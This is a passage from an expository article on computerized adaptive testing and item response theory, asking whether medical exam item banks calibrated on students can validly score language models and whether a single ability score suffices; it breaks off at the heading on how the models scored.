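# Adaptive testing of language models: whether human exam item banks carry over, and whether one ability score is enough

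## How adaptive testing works and what it assumes about its questions

In computerized adaptive testing (CAT), a computer picks each question based on the test-taker's answers so far. The next question is harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one. The questions, called items, come from an item bank, where each item has statistical properties that the examiners have already estimated. At the end, the computer reports the test-taker's ability as a single number, usually written θ (theta). Adaptive tests are short because test-takers don't spend time on items that are far too easy or far too hard for them. Seo (2017), in *Overview and current management of computerized adaptive testing in licensing/certification examinations*, estimates that an adaptive test needs about half as many items as a paper test of equal precision. The NCLEX, the licensing exam for nurses in the United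 States, has been adaptive since 1994.

Researchers now give such tests to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging computerized adaptive testing for cost-effective evaluation of large language models*, scored 38 language models with a Chinese bank of 2,815 multiple-choice medical items, using an average of 37 items per model. The items' properties had been estimated from the answers of more than 40,000 medical students. Whether such a score is a sound measure of a model's medical knowledge depends on two assumptions: that an item that is hard for students is equally hard for language models of the same ability, and that a single ability accounts for a model's answers. Both assumptions are built into the calculation that turns right and wrong answers into a score.

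### Difficulty, discrimination and guessing

Most adaptive tests rest on item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that give the probability of a right answer from the test-taker's ability and a few numbers attached to the item. Zheng and colleagues used the two-parameter logistic formula (2PL):

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of answering correctly. Ability and difficulty share one scale, so only the gap between them matters. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability near b. If b = 0 and a = 1, a test-taker with ability 0 answers correctly half the time, one with ability 1 about 73% of the time, and one with ability 2 about 88%. If a were 2, a test-taker with ability 1 would have an 88% chance and one with ability −1 only 12%, so the item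 would distinguish them much better. Seo describes items with difficulty near −2 as very easy and those near 2 as very difficult, and puts the practical ceiling for discrimination at about 3.

Under the 2PL the chance of a right answer falls towards zero for very weak test-takers. That is unrealistic for multiple choice, where anyone can guess. The three-parameter formula (3PL) adds a floor, c:

P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

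With c = 0.25, about the chance of guessing correctly among four options, a test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly instead of 50%. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used the 3PL for ATLAS, an adaptive test for language models. They interpret c as the chance that a weak model gets the item right for unintended reasons, which include more than blind guessing. The NCLEX uses the Rasch model, a simpler member of the same family that has no guessing floor and gives every item the same discrimination.

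Seo writes the exponent with an extra factor of 1.7, which brings the logistic curve to within 0.01 of an older formula based on the normal distribution. An item with a = 1 in Seo's formula has a = 1.7 in the one above, so values of a from different banks can be compared directly only if both include the factor or both omit it. All the numbers below omit it.

### One adaptive test, step by step

Suppose a bank holds items of every difficulty, all with a = 1 and no guessing, and a language model with no earlier results takes the test. The computer starts with an estimate of the model's ability, usually 0, the middle of the scale. ATLAS then chooses the item whose difficulty is closest to 0, while Zheng and colleagues drew the first item at random.

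From then on the computer looks for the item that will narrow down the ability most. The measure of this is Fisher information, which Li and colleagues give in its general form as the squared slope of the item's curve divided by P(1 − P). For the 2PL it reduces to

I(θ) = a² × P(θ) × (1 − P(θ))

An item with a = 1 and b = 0 gives a test-taker of ability 0 an even chance of answering correctly, so its information there is 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For a test-taker of ability 2, the same item has information 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.105. The examiner could have predicted that answer fairly well, and so learns less from it. Information also grows with the square of a. When ability matches difficulty, an item with a = 2 gives four times as much information as one with a = 1, so a computer that always picks the most informative item will keep choosing the most discriminating items in the bank. Guessing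 lowers information. With c = 0.25, the 0.25 at the item's own difficulty drops to 0.15, because some right answers are now lucky guesses.

The basic rule is to choose the unused item that gives the most information at the current ability estimate. ATLAS instead chooses at random from the five most informative items, to avoid relying too heavily on one type of item.

After each answer the computer revises the estimate. Zheng and colleagues and Li and colleagues both did this by expected a posteriori (EAP) estimation, which is an application of Bayes' rule. The computer starts from a prior, a distribution of plausible abilities before any answers come in, usually the standard normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It multiplies the prior at every value of θ by the probability of the observed answers at that θ. The mean of the resulting distribution is the new estimate:

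estimate = ∫ θ × L(θ) × prior(θ) dθ / ∫ L(θ) × prior(θ) dθ

L(θ) is the product of P(θ) for each right answer so far and 1 − P(θ) for each wrong one. The standard error of the estimate is the standard deviation of the same distribution, which is 1 before the first item.

If the language model answers an item of difficulty 0 correctly, the estimate rises from 0 to 0.41 and the standard error falls from 1 to 0.91. The best next item has a difficulty of about 0.41. A right answer to that item raises the estimate to 0.76, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.06. Either way, the standard error falls to about 0.84. *The NCLEX Uses Computer Adaptive Testing (CAT)*, a video for candidates from the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), which owns the NCLEX, shows a similar process. The estimate is near 0.5 after one right answer, with a very wide band of uncertainty that narrows with every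 further question.

The prior's drawback is that it pulls every estimate towards the middle of the scale, most strongly when there are few answers. The main alternative, maximum likelihood, uses no prior and takes the θ at which the observed answers are most probable. As Seo points out, it works only once the test-taker has given at least one right and one wrong answer. Before that, the estimate is plus or minus infinity.

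The cycle needs a stopping rule. Some tests end after a fixed number of items, and others end when the standard error (SE) falls below a threshold. Testers often express that threshold as a reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in ability. On a scale where abilities have a variance of 1, reliability is 1 − SE², so a standard error of 0.316 corresponds to a reliability of 0.90. The standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information, so reaching that threshold takes total information of about 10. A standard normal prior contributes 1, so the items must contribute about 9.

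The table lists the thresholds that Zheng and colleagues compared. Its item counts come from the arithmetic above, for items with a = 1.

| Standard error at stopping | Reliability | Total information needed | Items needed if all match the test-taker's ability | Items needed if all are two units too easy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.500 | 0.75 | 4 | about 12 | about 29 |
| 0.447 | 0.80 | 5 | about 16 | about 38 |
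| 0.387 | 0.85 | 6.7 | about 23 | about 54 |
| 0.316 | 0.90 | 10 | about 36 | about 86 |
| 0.224 | 0.95 | 20 | about 76 | about 181 |

Software differs in whether it counts the prior when computing the standard error. The published ATLAS algorithm uses item information only, so reaching a threshold of 0.316 would take about 40 matched items instead of 36. ATLAS also never stops before 30 items or continues past 500.

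The last column of the table shows what happens to a strong test-taker when a bank runs out of hard items. *Feasibility of applying computerized adaptive testing* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem among 1,541 medical students who took a Korean test that drew on a bank of 1,145 items. The test stopped at a standard error of 0.25 or after 50 items, whichever came first. The average student needed 28 items, but students at the top and bottom of the range reached the 50-item limit because the bank held too few items at their level.

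A small standard error does not show that the formula and the item numbers hold for a particular test-taker. When all items have the same discrimination, the estimate and its standard error depend on which items the test-taker saw and how many it got right, but not on which ones it got right. A language model that fails the easy items and passes the hard ones therefore gets the same score and stated precision as a student who gets the same number right on the same items by doing the reverse, even though the formula makes the model's pattern of answers very improbable. With unequal discriminations, the count becomes a weighted count, and different patterns with the same weighted count still get the same score and standard error. A reliability of 0.90 is likewise a measure of precision that assumes the formula and the item numbers hold for the test-taker.

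### Where the item numbers come from

Calibration estimates each item's difficulty and discrimination from the answers of a particular group of people, the reference group. The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, so examiners commonly fix both by giving the reference group a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the reference group is medical students, a difficulty of 1 means that a student one standard deviation above the average has an even chance of answering the item correctly. The reliability formula also depends on this choice, because it takes the variance of ability to be 1. A reliability of 0.90 on such a bank therefore describes how well the test would tell students apart. The same standard error would give a different reliability for a set of language models whose abilities are more or less spread out than the students'.

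Changing the zero and unit of the ability scale doesn't change the model's predictions. If every ability θ becomes Aθ + B, every difficulty b becomes Ab + B and every discrimination a becomes a/A, then a(θ − b) stays the same and so does every probability. An examining body can therefore build a bank of thousands of items, too many for any single group to sit, by giving different subsets to different groups and linking the results onto the scale of one reference group. Seo describes item parameters as linearly transformable in this way across samples from a population. Two intakes of medical students are samples from much the same population, but a set of language models is not obviously a sample from it, and the algebra doesn't guarantee that rescaling and shifting the students' difficulties will produce the models'.

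Apart from random error, a test-taker's score should not depend on which items they happened to get, but this holds only under certain conditions. *State of the psychometric methods*, a review of IRT in health questionnaires, lists four conditions under which scores don't depend on the item set and item parameters don't depend on the sample: one dominant factor underlies the answers, the items are locally independent, the chance of the keyed answer rises with the trait, and the formula fits the data.

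An adaptive test relies on that promise more heavily than a fixed one. On a fixed test everybody answers the same questions, so the percentages correct can at least be compared directly. In an adaptive test with well-matched items, nearly everybody gets about half of them right. Suppose two language models each answer 18 of 36 items correctly, one on hard items and the other on easy ones. The first model ranks higher only because of the difficulties recorded for the items, and if those difficulties are wrong for language models, the ranking can be wrong too.

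### Three assumptions

Unidimensionality is the assumption that one ability accounts for the relations among answers to different items. It fails in a medical bank if, among candidates with the same overall score, some are reliably strong in pharmacology and weak in obstetrics while others are the other way round. Most real examinations cover several topics, and nobody expects the assumption to hold perfectly. In practice, testers ask whether one factor dominates the rest enough for a single score to be serviceable. (The alternative, multidimensional IRT, gives each test-taker several abilities.)

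Local independence means that, at a given ability, the answer to one item doesn't help predict the answer to another. *Empirical comparison of item response theory models with rater's parameters* states formally that, given the ability, the probability of a whole set of answers is the product of the probabilities of the single answers. Two questions about the same patient's electrocardiogram violate this assumption, since a candidate who misreads the trace will probably miss both. The reported standard error is then too small, because the computer adds up information as though each answer were independent evidence. In the extreme case where a test of 36 matched items is really 18 pairs of near-copies, the computer counts 9 units of information when there are only 4.5, and reports a reliability of 0.90 when the true figure is about 0.82.

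Measurement invariance means that items relate to ability in the same way in two groups. An item that fails this condition shows differential item functioning (DIF), meaning it is harder for one group than for another at equal ability. *Ensuring Validity of NCLEX With DIF Analysis* (Woo and Dragan, 2012) describes a nursing item about an elderly patient's sleep that offered warm tea before bed as a wrong answer. A reviewer noted that Hispanic candidates might consider the tea appropriate. If students get 60% of a bank right and a language model gets 85%, that is a difference in ability, judging by the totals alone. DIF would be a difference on particular items that remains after matching students and models on ability.

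The harm from a lack of invariance depends on its pattern. If every item were one unit of difficulty easier for language models, each model's score would be about one unit too high. This would invalidate comparisons with students but not the ranking among models. If some items were easier for models and others harder, the error in a model's score would depend on which items the computer selected, and two equally able models could get different scores. The standard error would not account for these errors.

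The three assumptions can fail together. If two groups differ in a second ability, such as skill at reading long case descriptions, and the analyst's model includes only one ability, the items that require the second ability will show DIF. Those items can also be locally dependent on each other. An analyst who finds one of these problems in a bank should check for the others.

### How licensing bodies use adaptive tests and keep up their banks

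Examining bodies that run adaptive tests for people check these assumptions, and their routines show that keeping an item bank usable takes a lot of continuous work. Most of them also need less information from the score than a model leaderboard does, because they only have to decide pass or fail. According to NCSBN's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)*, the NCLEX normally stops when there is 95% certainty that the candidate is above or below the passing standard. The explanatory video gives a minimum of 85 questions and a maximum of 150, and a candidate close to the passing standard may well reach the maximum. The National Registry of Emergency Medical Technicians (NREMT), which certifies ambulance staff in the United States, applies the same 95% rule. According to NREMT's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)*, its tests start with an item slightly below the passing standard.

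Adaptive tests can select items by content as well as by information. NCSBN (2011) described a procedure that first chooses the content area, so that every candidate's test matches the published test plan, and then looks for an item the candidate has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Under the Rasch model, such an item gives the most information. Seo notes that this kind of content balancing makes tests longer and still gives only one estimate of general ability, with no separate estimate for each area.

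Candidates answer new NCLEX items unscored, mixed in with the scored ones. An item enters the scored bank only after a large sample has answered it and its statistics have met the standard. Staff check the answer keys before releasing a pool of items and run a preliminary analysis soon afterward, and NCSBN continuously monitors the items' fit to the Rasch model. The certification board of the American Society for Clinical Pathology (ASCP BOC), which examines laboratory staff, follows a similar routine. According to its *Examination Cycle and Process*, it runs a Rasch analysis on all its questions and monitors their difficulty, how well they differentiate between candidates, and their displacement, which is how far an item's observed difficulty has drifted from the value on file. It also checks how many candidates choose each wrong option, and surveys the profession every five to seven years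 to keep the content current.

The NCLEX check for DIF is the most relevant to language models. Woo and Dragan report that NCSBN ran it twice a year, comparing men with women and each of several ethnic groups with white candidates. An item needed at least 50 answers from the smaller group and 400 from the larger. Analysts estimated the item's difficulty separately in each group and flagged it if the two values differed by at least 0.5 logits (the unit of the Rasch scale) and the difference was significant at the 0.0001 level. A 0.5-logit shift in difficulty changes a 50% chance of answering correctly to about 62% or 38%.

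A panel of at least five people reviewed the flagged items, more than 500 in a typical two-day meeting, and less than 2% of all flagged items were removed for real bias in their content. For example, men did worse than women of equal ability on many obstetrics items and better on many items about operating medical equipment, but such items stayed in because both topics are part of a nurse's work. Statistical DIF is therefore common even in a carefully maintained bank, and it is not enough to determine whether an item is unfair.

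NCSBN excluded a large group of candidates, those trained outside the United States, from these comparisons. Woo and Dragan explain that differences between countries' nursing curricula could have confounded the results and made them impossible to interpret. A bank that passes such a check has therefore passed it only for people with broadly the same training, and the result is not evidence about a test-taker that learned the subject in an entirely different way.

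## What happens to a single score when answers depend on several abilities

Since the late 1970s, psychometricians, the statisticians of testing, have mainly used simulation to study how far a single score goes wrong when a test measures more than one ability. They invent test-takers with two or more abilities, generate answers from those abilities, fit a one-ability model to the answers, and compare its estimates with the true abilities. In most of these studies, the single score is a weighted average of the abilities, and the weights depend on the items. The weights can differ between low and high scores even when everyone answers the same items. Adaptive tests add to the problem because test-takers answer different items.

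### A formula with two abilities

With two abilities, the most common formula in multidimensional IRT (MIRT) is

P(θ1, θ2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a1θ1 + a2θ2 + d)))

An item now has a separate discrimination for each ability, a1 and a2, while d sets how easy it is overall. If a2 is 0, the formula becomes the 2PL again, with difficulty b = −d/a1.

This model is compensatory, meaning strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other. On an item with a1 = a2 = 1 and d = 0, test-takers with abilities (1, −1), (0, 0) and (−2, 2) all have an even chance of answering correctly. But some questions, such as drug-dose calculations, need both pharmacology and arithmetic, and someone who can't do the arithmetic will usually get them wrong however much pharmacology they know. Noncompensatory models multiply a separate probability for each ability, so chances of 90% and 20% on the two parts give 18%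 on the item.

The choice between compensatory and noncompensatory models may matter less than one would expect. In *A Comparison Study of the Unidimensional IRT Estimation of Compensatory and Noncompensatory*, Ackerman (1987) built noncompensatory items to match 40 compensatory ones as closely as possible. The two sets differed mainly at combinations of abilities that few test-takers have.

An item bank can draw on several abilities and still fit a one-ability model. Suppose every item in a medical bank depends on medical knowledge (θ1) and reading skill (θ2), with weights a1 and a2 in the ratio two to one. Then a1θ1 + a2θ2 = a1(θ1 + 0.5θ2) for every item, so the single quantity θ1 + 0.5θ2 accounts for all the answers and the bank is statistically unidimensional. If the ratio differs between items, no single quantity accounts for all the answers.

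### What a one-ability calibration recovers

When the ratios differ, no single composite of the abilities fits every item, and the calibration settles on a compromise. Wang (1986) described this as the reference composite. For two uncorrelated abilities it is approximately the sum w1θ1 + w2θ2, with w1² + w2² = 1, that makes the following quantity as large as possible over all items i:

Σ (a1i × w1 + a2i × w2)²

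An ability gets a large weight in the single score if many items measure it, or if a few items measure it very precisely. The item writers may never have chosen these weights.

The formula can't determine the composite when half the items measure only θ1 and half only θ2, all equally sharply, because every pair of weights gives the same sum. Chance variation in the data then decides the composite. Greaud (1988) simulated 2,000 test-takers on 98 items split this way. As the correlation between the abilities fell, the estimated ability moved closer to one of the two. The number of right answers didn't shift in this way.

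Reckase (1979), in *Unifactor Latent Trait Models Applied to Multifactor Tests*, had found something similar in simulated and real 50-item tests. Between 176 and 3,126 people took each real test. When one factor dominated a test, ability estimates from a one-parameter model and from the 3PL both followed it closely. When two or more factors were equally strong, the one-parameter model's estimates reflected a combination of them, but the 3PL's followed only one. Unlike the one-parameter model, the 3PL estimates a discrimination for each item, so its calibration can favor one group of items over another.

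Calibrating a bank on a single score can distort both discrimination and difficulty. Suppose a bank is split evenly between recall and calculation items, each with a discrimination of 1.5 on its own ability, and is calibrated on students whose two abilities correlate at 0.5. Because the abilities are correlated, the composite is their even average, which correlates 0.87 with recall. A recall item therefore separates students less sharply along the composite than along recall itself, and its estimated discrimination drops from 1.5 to about 1.2. A recall item with a true difficulty of 1 gets an estimated difficulty of about 1.15. If the abilities correlate at 0.9 instead, the estimates are close to the true values, with a discrimination of about 1.43 and a difficulty of about 1.03.

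The problem is worse when the bank has more items of one kind than the other. If 80% of the items test recall and the correlation is again 0.5, the reference composite is close to recall. The recall items then get an estimated discrimination of about 1.48 and the calculation items only about 0.74, although each kind measures its own ability equally well. An examiner looking at these estimates would judge the calculation items to be poor.

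An item's difficulty can also change with who takes the test. When McCauley and Mendoza (1985) lowered one simulated group's average on a second ability, the estimated difficulties changed more than the discriminations. In the compensatory formula, a group one unit weaker on the second ability will find an item with a1 = 1.5 and a2 = 0.5 harder by 0.5/1.5, or a third of a unit, at equal θ1.

Ansley and Forsyth (1985) simulated noncompensatory tests of 30 and 60 items, using item difficulties from an actual test. They used 1,000 and 2,000 test-takers and correlations between the two abilities from 0 to 0.95. The estimated ability was closest to the average of the two true abilities, and the estimated discrimination was closest to the average of the two true discriminations. The estimated difficulties were higher than the true difficulties on the first ability. Way, Ansley and Forsyth (1986)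 repeated the simulation with compensatory items. The estimated ability was again roughly the average of the two true abilities, but the estimated discrimination was now closer to the sum of the two true discriminations.

Ackerman's 40 items ran from easy ones that mostly measured one ability to hard ones that mostly measured the other. Ackerman simulated 1,000 test-takers at each of four levels of correlation between the two abilities. When the abilities were uncorrelated, the single estimate correlated only about 0.59 with each. Even a perfect measure of the average of two uncorrelated abilities would correlate only 0.71 with each. When the abilities correlated at 0.9, the estimate's correlation with each rose to about 0.95. The estimated difficulties stayed in the right order throughout, and in every compensatory data set they correlated 0.99 with the true ones, so a bank can have its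 items in the right order of difficulty even when its scores measure neither ability well.

### Two language models with opposite strengths

Suppose half the items in a bank test recall and half test calculation, and students' abilities in the two are perfectly correlated. The bank will then look unidimensional, and every item can have the same discrimination (a = 1.5) and difficulty (b = 0), whichever ability it tests.

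Two language models take tests from this bank. Model A has abilities (1, 0) in recall and calculation, and Model B has (0, 1). Each has an 82% chance of answering correctly on items that test its stronger ability and a 50% chance on the others. Ignoring the prior and luck, the score is the θ at which the one-ability formula gives the observed share of right answers.

| Share of recall items in the test | Model A: right answers | Model A: score | Model B: right answers | Model B: score |
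| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 66% | 0.44 | 66% | 0.44 |
| 80% | 75% | 0.75 | 56% | 0.17 |
| 20% | 56% | 0.17 | 75% | 0.75 |

The models tie on the even mix. Model A leads by 0.58 when 80% of the items test recall, and Model B leads by the same amount when 80% test calculation. That gap is well above a stopping standard error of 0.316. If one model took both uneven tests, its two scores would also differ by 0.58.

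A longer test reduces the standard error but not the gap between the scores. About 20 of these items are enough to bring the standard error down to 0.316. With 200 items in the same 80:20 mix, the standard error would be about 0.1 and the gap would still be 0.58. Matching the items' difficulty to the running estimate, as an adaptive test does, widens the gap slightly, with the scores settling at about 0.82 and 0.18.

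The general rule, for items that each test a single ability, is that the score is roughly

score ≈ (I1 × θ1 + I2 × θ2) / (I1 + I2)

where I1 is the total information from the items that test the first ability and I2 the total from those that test the second. The approximation comes from the equation that the maximum-likelihood score must satisfy, and it works best when the two abilities are close together. Here it gives 0.8 and 0.2 for the 80:20 mix.

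The standard error doesn't reflect this because the answers aren't locally independent. Among test-takers with the same average of the two abilities, one who gets a recall item right is more likely to be strong in recall, and so more likely to get the next recall item right. The recall items all shift a test-taker's score in the same direction, so adding more of them doesn't average the error out. In an even mix, the calculation items shift the score in the opposite direction and cancel the error. In an 80:20 mix, the score differs from the even average by about 0.3 times the difference between the two abilities.

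The typical size of this error depends on how strongly the abilities correlate. The table gives approximate figures for an 80:20 test when the examiner wants to measure the even average, in a population where each ability has a standard deviation of 1.

| Correlation between the abilities | Typical error from the uneven mix | Standard error on the computer's report | Actual standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
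| 0 | 0.42 | 0.316 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.316 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.316 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.316 | 0.34 |

### Why adaptive selection makes the mix uneven

An adaptive test could become as lopsided as the 80:20 test because its selection rule can systematically favor one kind of item. Random selection would rarely have this result. If 20 items were drawn at random from a bank that was half recall, 16 or more would be recall items about 0.6% of the time.

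One reason is that the rule tends to select highly discriminating items. In the bank with 80% recall items, the calibration gave recall items a discrimination of 1.48 and calculation items 0.74. At matched difficulty, a recall item therefore appears to carry four times as much information, and a computer that always picks the most informative item will choose almost nothing else until suitable recall items run out. A bank that is 20% calculation can produce a test with hardly any calculation. Ackerman (1991), in *The use of unidimensional parameter estimates of multidimensional items in adaptive testing*, found this pattern in simulated adaptive tests. Items whose mix of abilities was close to the calibrated composite got higher estimated discriminations and so were more likely to be selected. Ackerman describes the calibration as tending to "filter out" the multidimensionality. This makes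 the test more consistent but narrows what it measures.

The other reason is that content and difficulty often go together. If a bank's calculation items are mostly hard and its recall items mostly easy, an adaptive test will give strong test-takers mostly calculation and weak ones mostly recall. Reckase, Carlson, Ackerman and Spray (1986) simulated an extreme case with 20 items. Ten easy items measured only one ability, and ten harder items measured only another. Low scorers differed mainly on the first ability and high scorers mainly on the second, so a one-point difference meant different things at the two ends of the scale. All the simulated test-takers answered the same items. An adaptive test makes this problem worse, because it gives weak test-takers few of the hard items and strong ones few of the easy items.

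This can also happen with real exam content. In a 1987 version of the adaptive study, Ackerman estimated two-dimensional item properties from 3,000 people's answers to a 40-item mathematics test used in US college admissions, then used them to simulate a bank of 96 items, 16 in each of six content areas. When 1,000 simulated test-takers took adaptive tests drawn from this bank, the mix of content varied with their ability.

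Folk and Green (1989), in *Adaptive estimation when the unidimensionality assumption of IRT is violated*, compared adaptive and fixed tests built from two-dimensional item sets, using simulated populations in which the two abilities correlated to different degrees. Scores on the adaptive tests tended to follow one ability or the other instead of a composite. IRT scores on the fixed tests did the same, but less strongly, and the number of right answers was equally related to both abilities. So the calibration and the scoring already make the score favour one ability, and adaptive selection strengthens this effect.

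The ranking of test-takers also becomes less accurate. Weiss and Suhadolnik (1982) simulated adaptive tests for 1,700 test-takers. As they raised the number of factors from one to four and made the extra factors stronger, the ability estimates moved further from their true values and the order of the test-takers changed.

These studies are good evidence about the mechanism, since the researchers knew the true abilities. They are less informative about how large the effect would be on any given item bank, because several used extreme item sets or uncorrelated abilities, and most of the early simulations ran each condition only once.

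### When one score is good enough

The same literature also suggests that a single score can be adequate, mainly when the abilities are correlated. If people who are good at recall are nearly always good at calculation, it makes little difference which of the two a test emphasizes. Doody (1985) simulated easy and hard tests with eight levels of correlation between two abilities and concluded that a one-ability model described the data well when the correlation was above 0.5. Drasgow and Parsons (1983) found that a one-ability model was adequate if the test had a sufficiently strong general factor. Without one, the calibration reflected the strongest group of items.

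Real examinations often meet this condition. *Exploring the Robustness of a Unidimensional Item Response Theory Model* found minor dimensions in interim mathematics tests, but adding them to the model hardly changed the estimates. The paper also warns that dimensions missing from the model can distort item parameters and inflate reliability.

Spray, Abdel-fattah and colleagues (1997), in *Unidimensional Approximations for a Computerized Classification Test When the Item Pool*, tested how well a one-ability model classifies candidates when items depend on two abilities, in a setting closer to licensing. They started from 360 mathematics items with two known dimensions, made the second dimension stronger or weaker, and set the correlation between the abilities at 0 or 0.5. They then gave each version of the computerized pass/fail test to 100,000 simulated candidates. With realistic limits on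 test length and item reuse, the test misclassified 3.9% of candidates on average, about the same as in earlier work with one-dimensional banks. Without those limits, and with the second dimension at its strongest, the average was 5.6%.

That result is reassuring for pass/fail tests, but it doesn't transfer easily to a ranking of language models. The test's items were chosen for their information at the passing score, so all candidates saw much the same items, whereas an adaptive ranking chooses items to suit each model's estimated ability. Errors in the scores of candidates far from the passing mark also don't affect a pass/fail decision, but errors anywhere on the scale can change a ranking.

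William Stout (1990) formalized the tolerance for small departures from a single ability as essential unidimensionality. Local independence requires every pair of items to be independent once ability is accounted for. Stout's weaker condition, essential independence, requires only that the average size of the remaining covariances between pairs shrink to zero as the test gets longer. A bank is essentially unidimensional if accounting for one ability is enough to meet this weaker condition.

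A test made up of pairs of near-copies meets the condition. With 36 items there are 630 pairs, but only the 18 pairs of near-copies are dependent, and that share falls as the test grows. A test split evenly between recall and calculation fails the condition if the two abilities are distinct, because about half the pairs are of the same kind and stay related however long the test is. However, the condition describes very long tests, and adaptive tests are short. It also doesn't guarantee anything about the 30 or 40 items that a selection rule picks from an essentially unidimensional bank.

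Whether to model several abilities also depends on the purpose of the test. Luecht (1996), in *Multidimensional computerized adaptive testing in a certification or licensure context*, written at the National Board of Medical Examiners, accepts that medical licensing tests may well be multidimensional but argues that this is irrelevant. The plan for such a test can have several hundred combinations of topic, task and organ system, far too many to model as separate abilities. If the only output is a total score or a pass/fail decision, splitting the test into statistical factors and then recombining them may add little. The case for modeling several abilities begins when somebody needs subscores, for example to show a candidate's weak areas.

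The argument works well for a licensing test, where content experts choose the mix and quotas hold it fixed for every candidate, so the weighting is deliberate and roughly the same for everyone. Without quotas, a total score has no fixed meaning. High correlations among medical students also don't show that the same abilities go together in language models, so that has to be tested separately in item-level studies.

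### Estimating several abilities at once

Multidimensional adaptive testing keeps a separate estimate for each ability and chooses items to improve all of them together. Segall (1996) developed a Bayesian version in *Multidimensional Adaptive Testing*, using a joint prior that includes the correlations between abilities. The uncertainty about a test-taker is an ellipsoid in several dimensions instead of an interval on a line. After each answer, the computer picks the item that will shrink the ellipsoid's volume the most.

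For example, suppose a test measures two uncorrelated abilities, recall and calculation, each with a standard normal prior that contributes 1 unit of information. After the test-taker answers five recall items worth 0.5 units apiece, recall has 3.5 units and calculation has 1. When each item tests only one ability, minimizing the volume means maximizing the product of these totals. Another recall item would raise the product from 3.5 to 4.0, while a calculation item of the same quality would raise it to 5.25, so the computer chooses the calculation item. Under the one-ability rule, the two items would tie.

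When abilities correlate, an answer to a question testing one is also evidence about the others. Segall measured how much this helps on a nine-part aptitude battery from the US armed services, with a bank of 1,145 items. The correlations between abilities ranged from 0.15 to 0.91. For most parts of the battery, a single multidimensional test with 80 items was at least as reliable as nine separate adaptive tests with 120 items in total. The table gives the simulated reliabilities for five of the nine parts.

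| Part of the battery | Separate tests, 120 items in total | The same 120 items, scored jointly | Multidimensional test, 80 items in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General science | 0.904 | 0.938 | 0.914 |
| Arithmetic reasoning | 0.928 | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Paragraph comprehension | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.940 |
| Auto information | 0.902 | 0.914 | 0.899 |
| Math knowledge | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.938 |

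Paragraph comprehension gained the most because it correlated above 0.8 with general science, arithmetic reasoning and word knowledge. Six paragraph comprehension items in the joint test gave a higher reliability than ten in the separate test. The middle column shows that much of the improvement came from changing only the scoring, not the choice of items. If the abilities were uncorrelated and each item tested only one of them, the method would reduce to separate adaptive tests.

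In the two-model example, a multidimensional test with enough items of both kinds would give scores close to (1, 0) for Model A and (0, 1) for Model B, whatever the mix of items. An examiner who wanted one number would then have to choose how to weight the two abilities. Segall points out that content restrictions in a one-ability test already imply some weighting, whereas in a multidimensional test the examiner has to state it.

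The gains depend on having the right correlations. Segall drew the simulated test-takers from the same correlation matrix that served as the prior. A prior based on students could mislead when the test-takers are language models. Suppose recall and calculation correlate at 0.8 in the student prior, and Model A's true abilities are 1 in recall and 0 in calculation. If it answers about nine well-matched items of each kind in line with those abilities, its estimates would be about 0.70 and 0.20, which is half the true difference. With a prior correlation of zero, the estimates would be about 0.83 and 0.

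Calibration also needs more data, because each item has more properties to estimate. Popp (2004), in *The Effects on Parameter Estimation of Sample Size Ratio, Test Length and Trait Correlation*, simulated a two-dimensional compensatory model and found that estimates were much worse with small samples and short tests, and worse still when the abilities were correlated. Multidimensional testing has the most to offer when abilities are correlated, so the need for data is greatest where the method is most useful. If different groups answer different parts of the bank, the examiners also need enough shared items on every ability to put the results on a common scale.

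Segall's own simulation used a simpler method. Each item counted towards one ability only, and its properties came from an ordinary one-ability calibration of its part of the battery, so only the correlation matrix still had to be estimated. Luecht and Miller (1992), in *Unidimensional calibrations and interpretations of composite traits for multidimensional tests*, proposed a related two-stage approach, which groups items that measure a similar mix of abilities and then calibrates each group with a one-ability model. In simulated data, this gave more robust estimates and scores that were easier to interpret, with almost no loss of fit. Both methods depend on assigning items to the right groups. Medical school subjects such as pharmacology and obstetrics are a natural starting point for grouping items when testing students, but language models' strengths and weaknesses may not follow the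 same lines.

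## A medical question bank calibrated on students, tried on 38 language models

Medical benchmarks for language models are mostly public, so a model may have seen many of the questions in training. They are also long. One of them, Med-HALT, has 59,254 questions. Zheng and colleagues asked whether a short adaptive test drawn from a secret bank could replace them. Their 2,815 items came from China's National Center for Health Professions Education Development, which uses them in a national exam for medical students. The Center doesn't publish the items, so language models are less likely to have memorized them.

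### The bank and the simulation

*Psychometric evaluation of a national exam for clinical undergraduates* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes the exam. Students take it near the end of their fourth year, before their clinical placements, and answer 300 multiple-choice items with five options each. Preclinical subjects such as physiology and pharmacology make up 40–45% of the content, clinical medicine another 40–45%, and preventive medicine and medical humanities the rest.

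In the bank that Zheng and colleagues used, the average item has a difficulty of −0.01 and a discrimination of 1.01. The items vary little, with standard deviations of 0.20 for difficulty and 0.08 for discrimination, although difficulty ranges from −1.11 to 1.44 and discrimination from 0.44 to 1.52.

Before testing any language models, the researchers compared adaptive and random item selection on 3,600 simulated test-takers, 100 at each of 36 ability levels between −3.5 and 3.5. After 50 items, the typical error in the ability estimate was 0.40 with adaptive selection and 0.51 with random. The adaptive test needed 58 items on average to bring the standard error down to 0.316, and the random test 89. A stricter threshold of 0.224 required 149 items even with adaptive selection. The researchers chose 0.316 as their threshold, at which the adaptive scores correlated 0.988 with the true abilities.

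The simulated answers came from the same formula and item properties that the computer used for scoring. The simulation therefore measures the test's efficiency when all its assumptions hold, and could not have revealed that any of them failed.

### How the models scored

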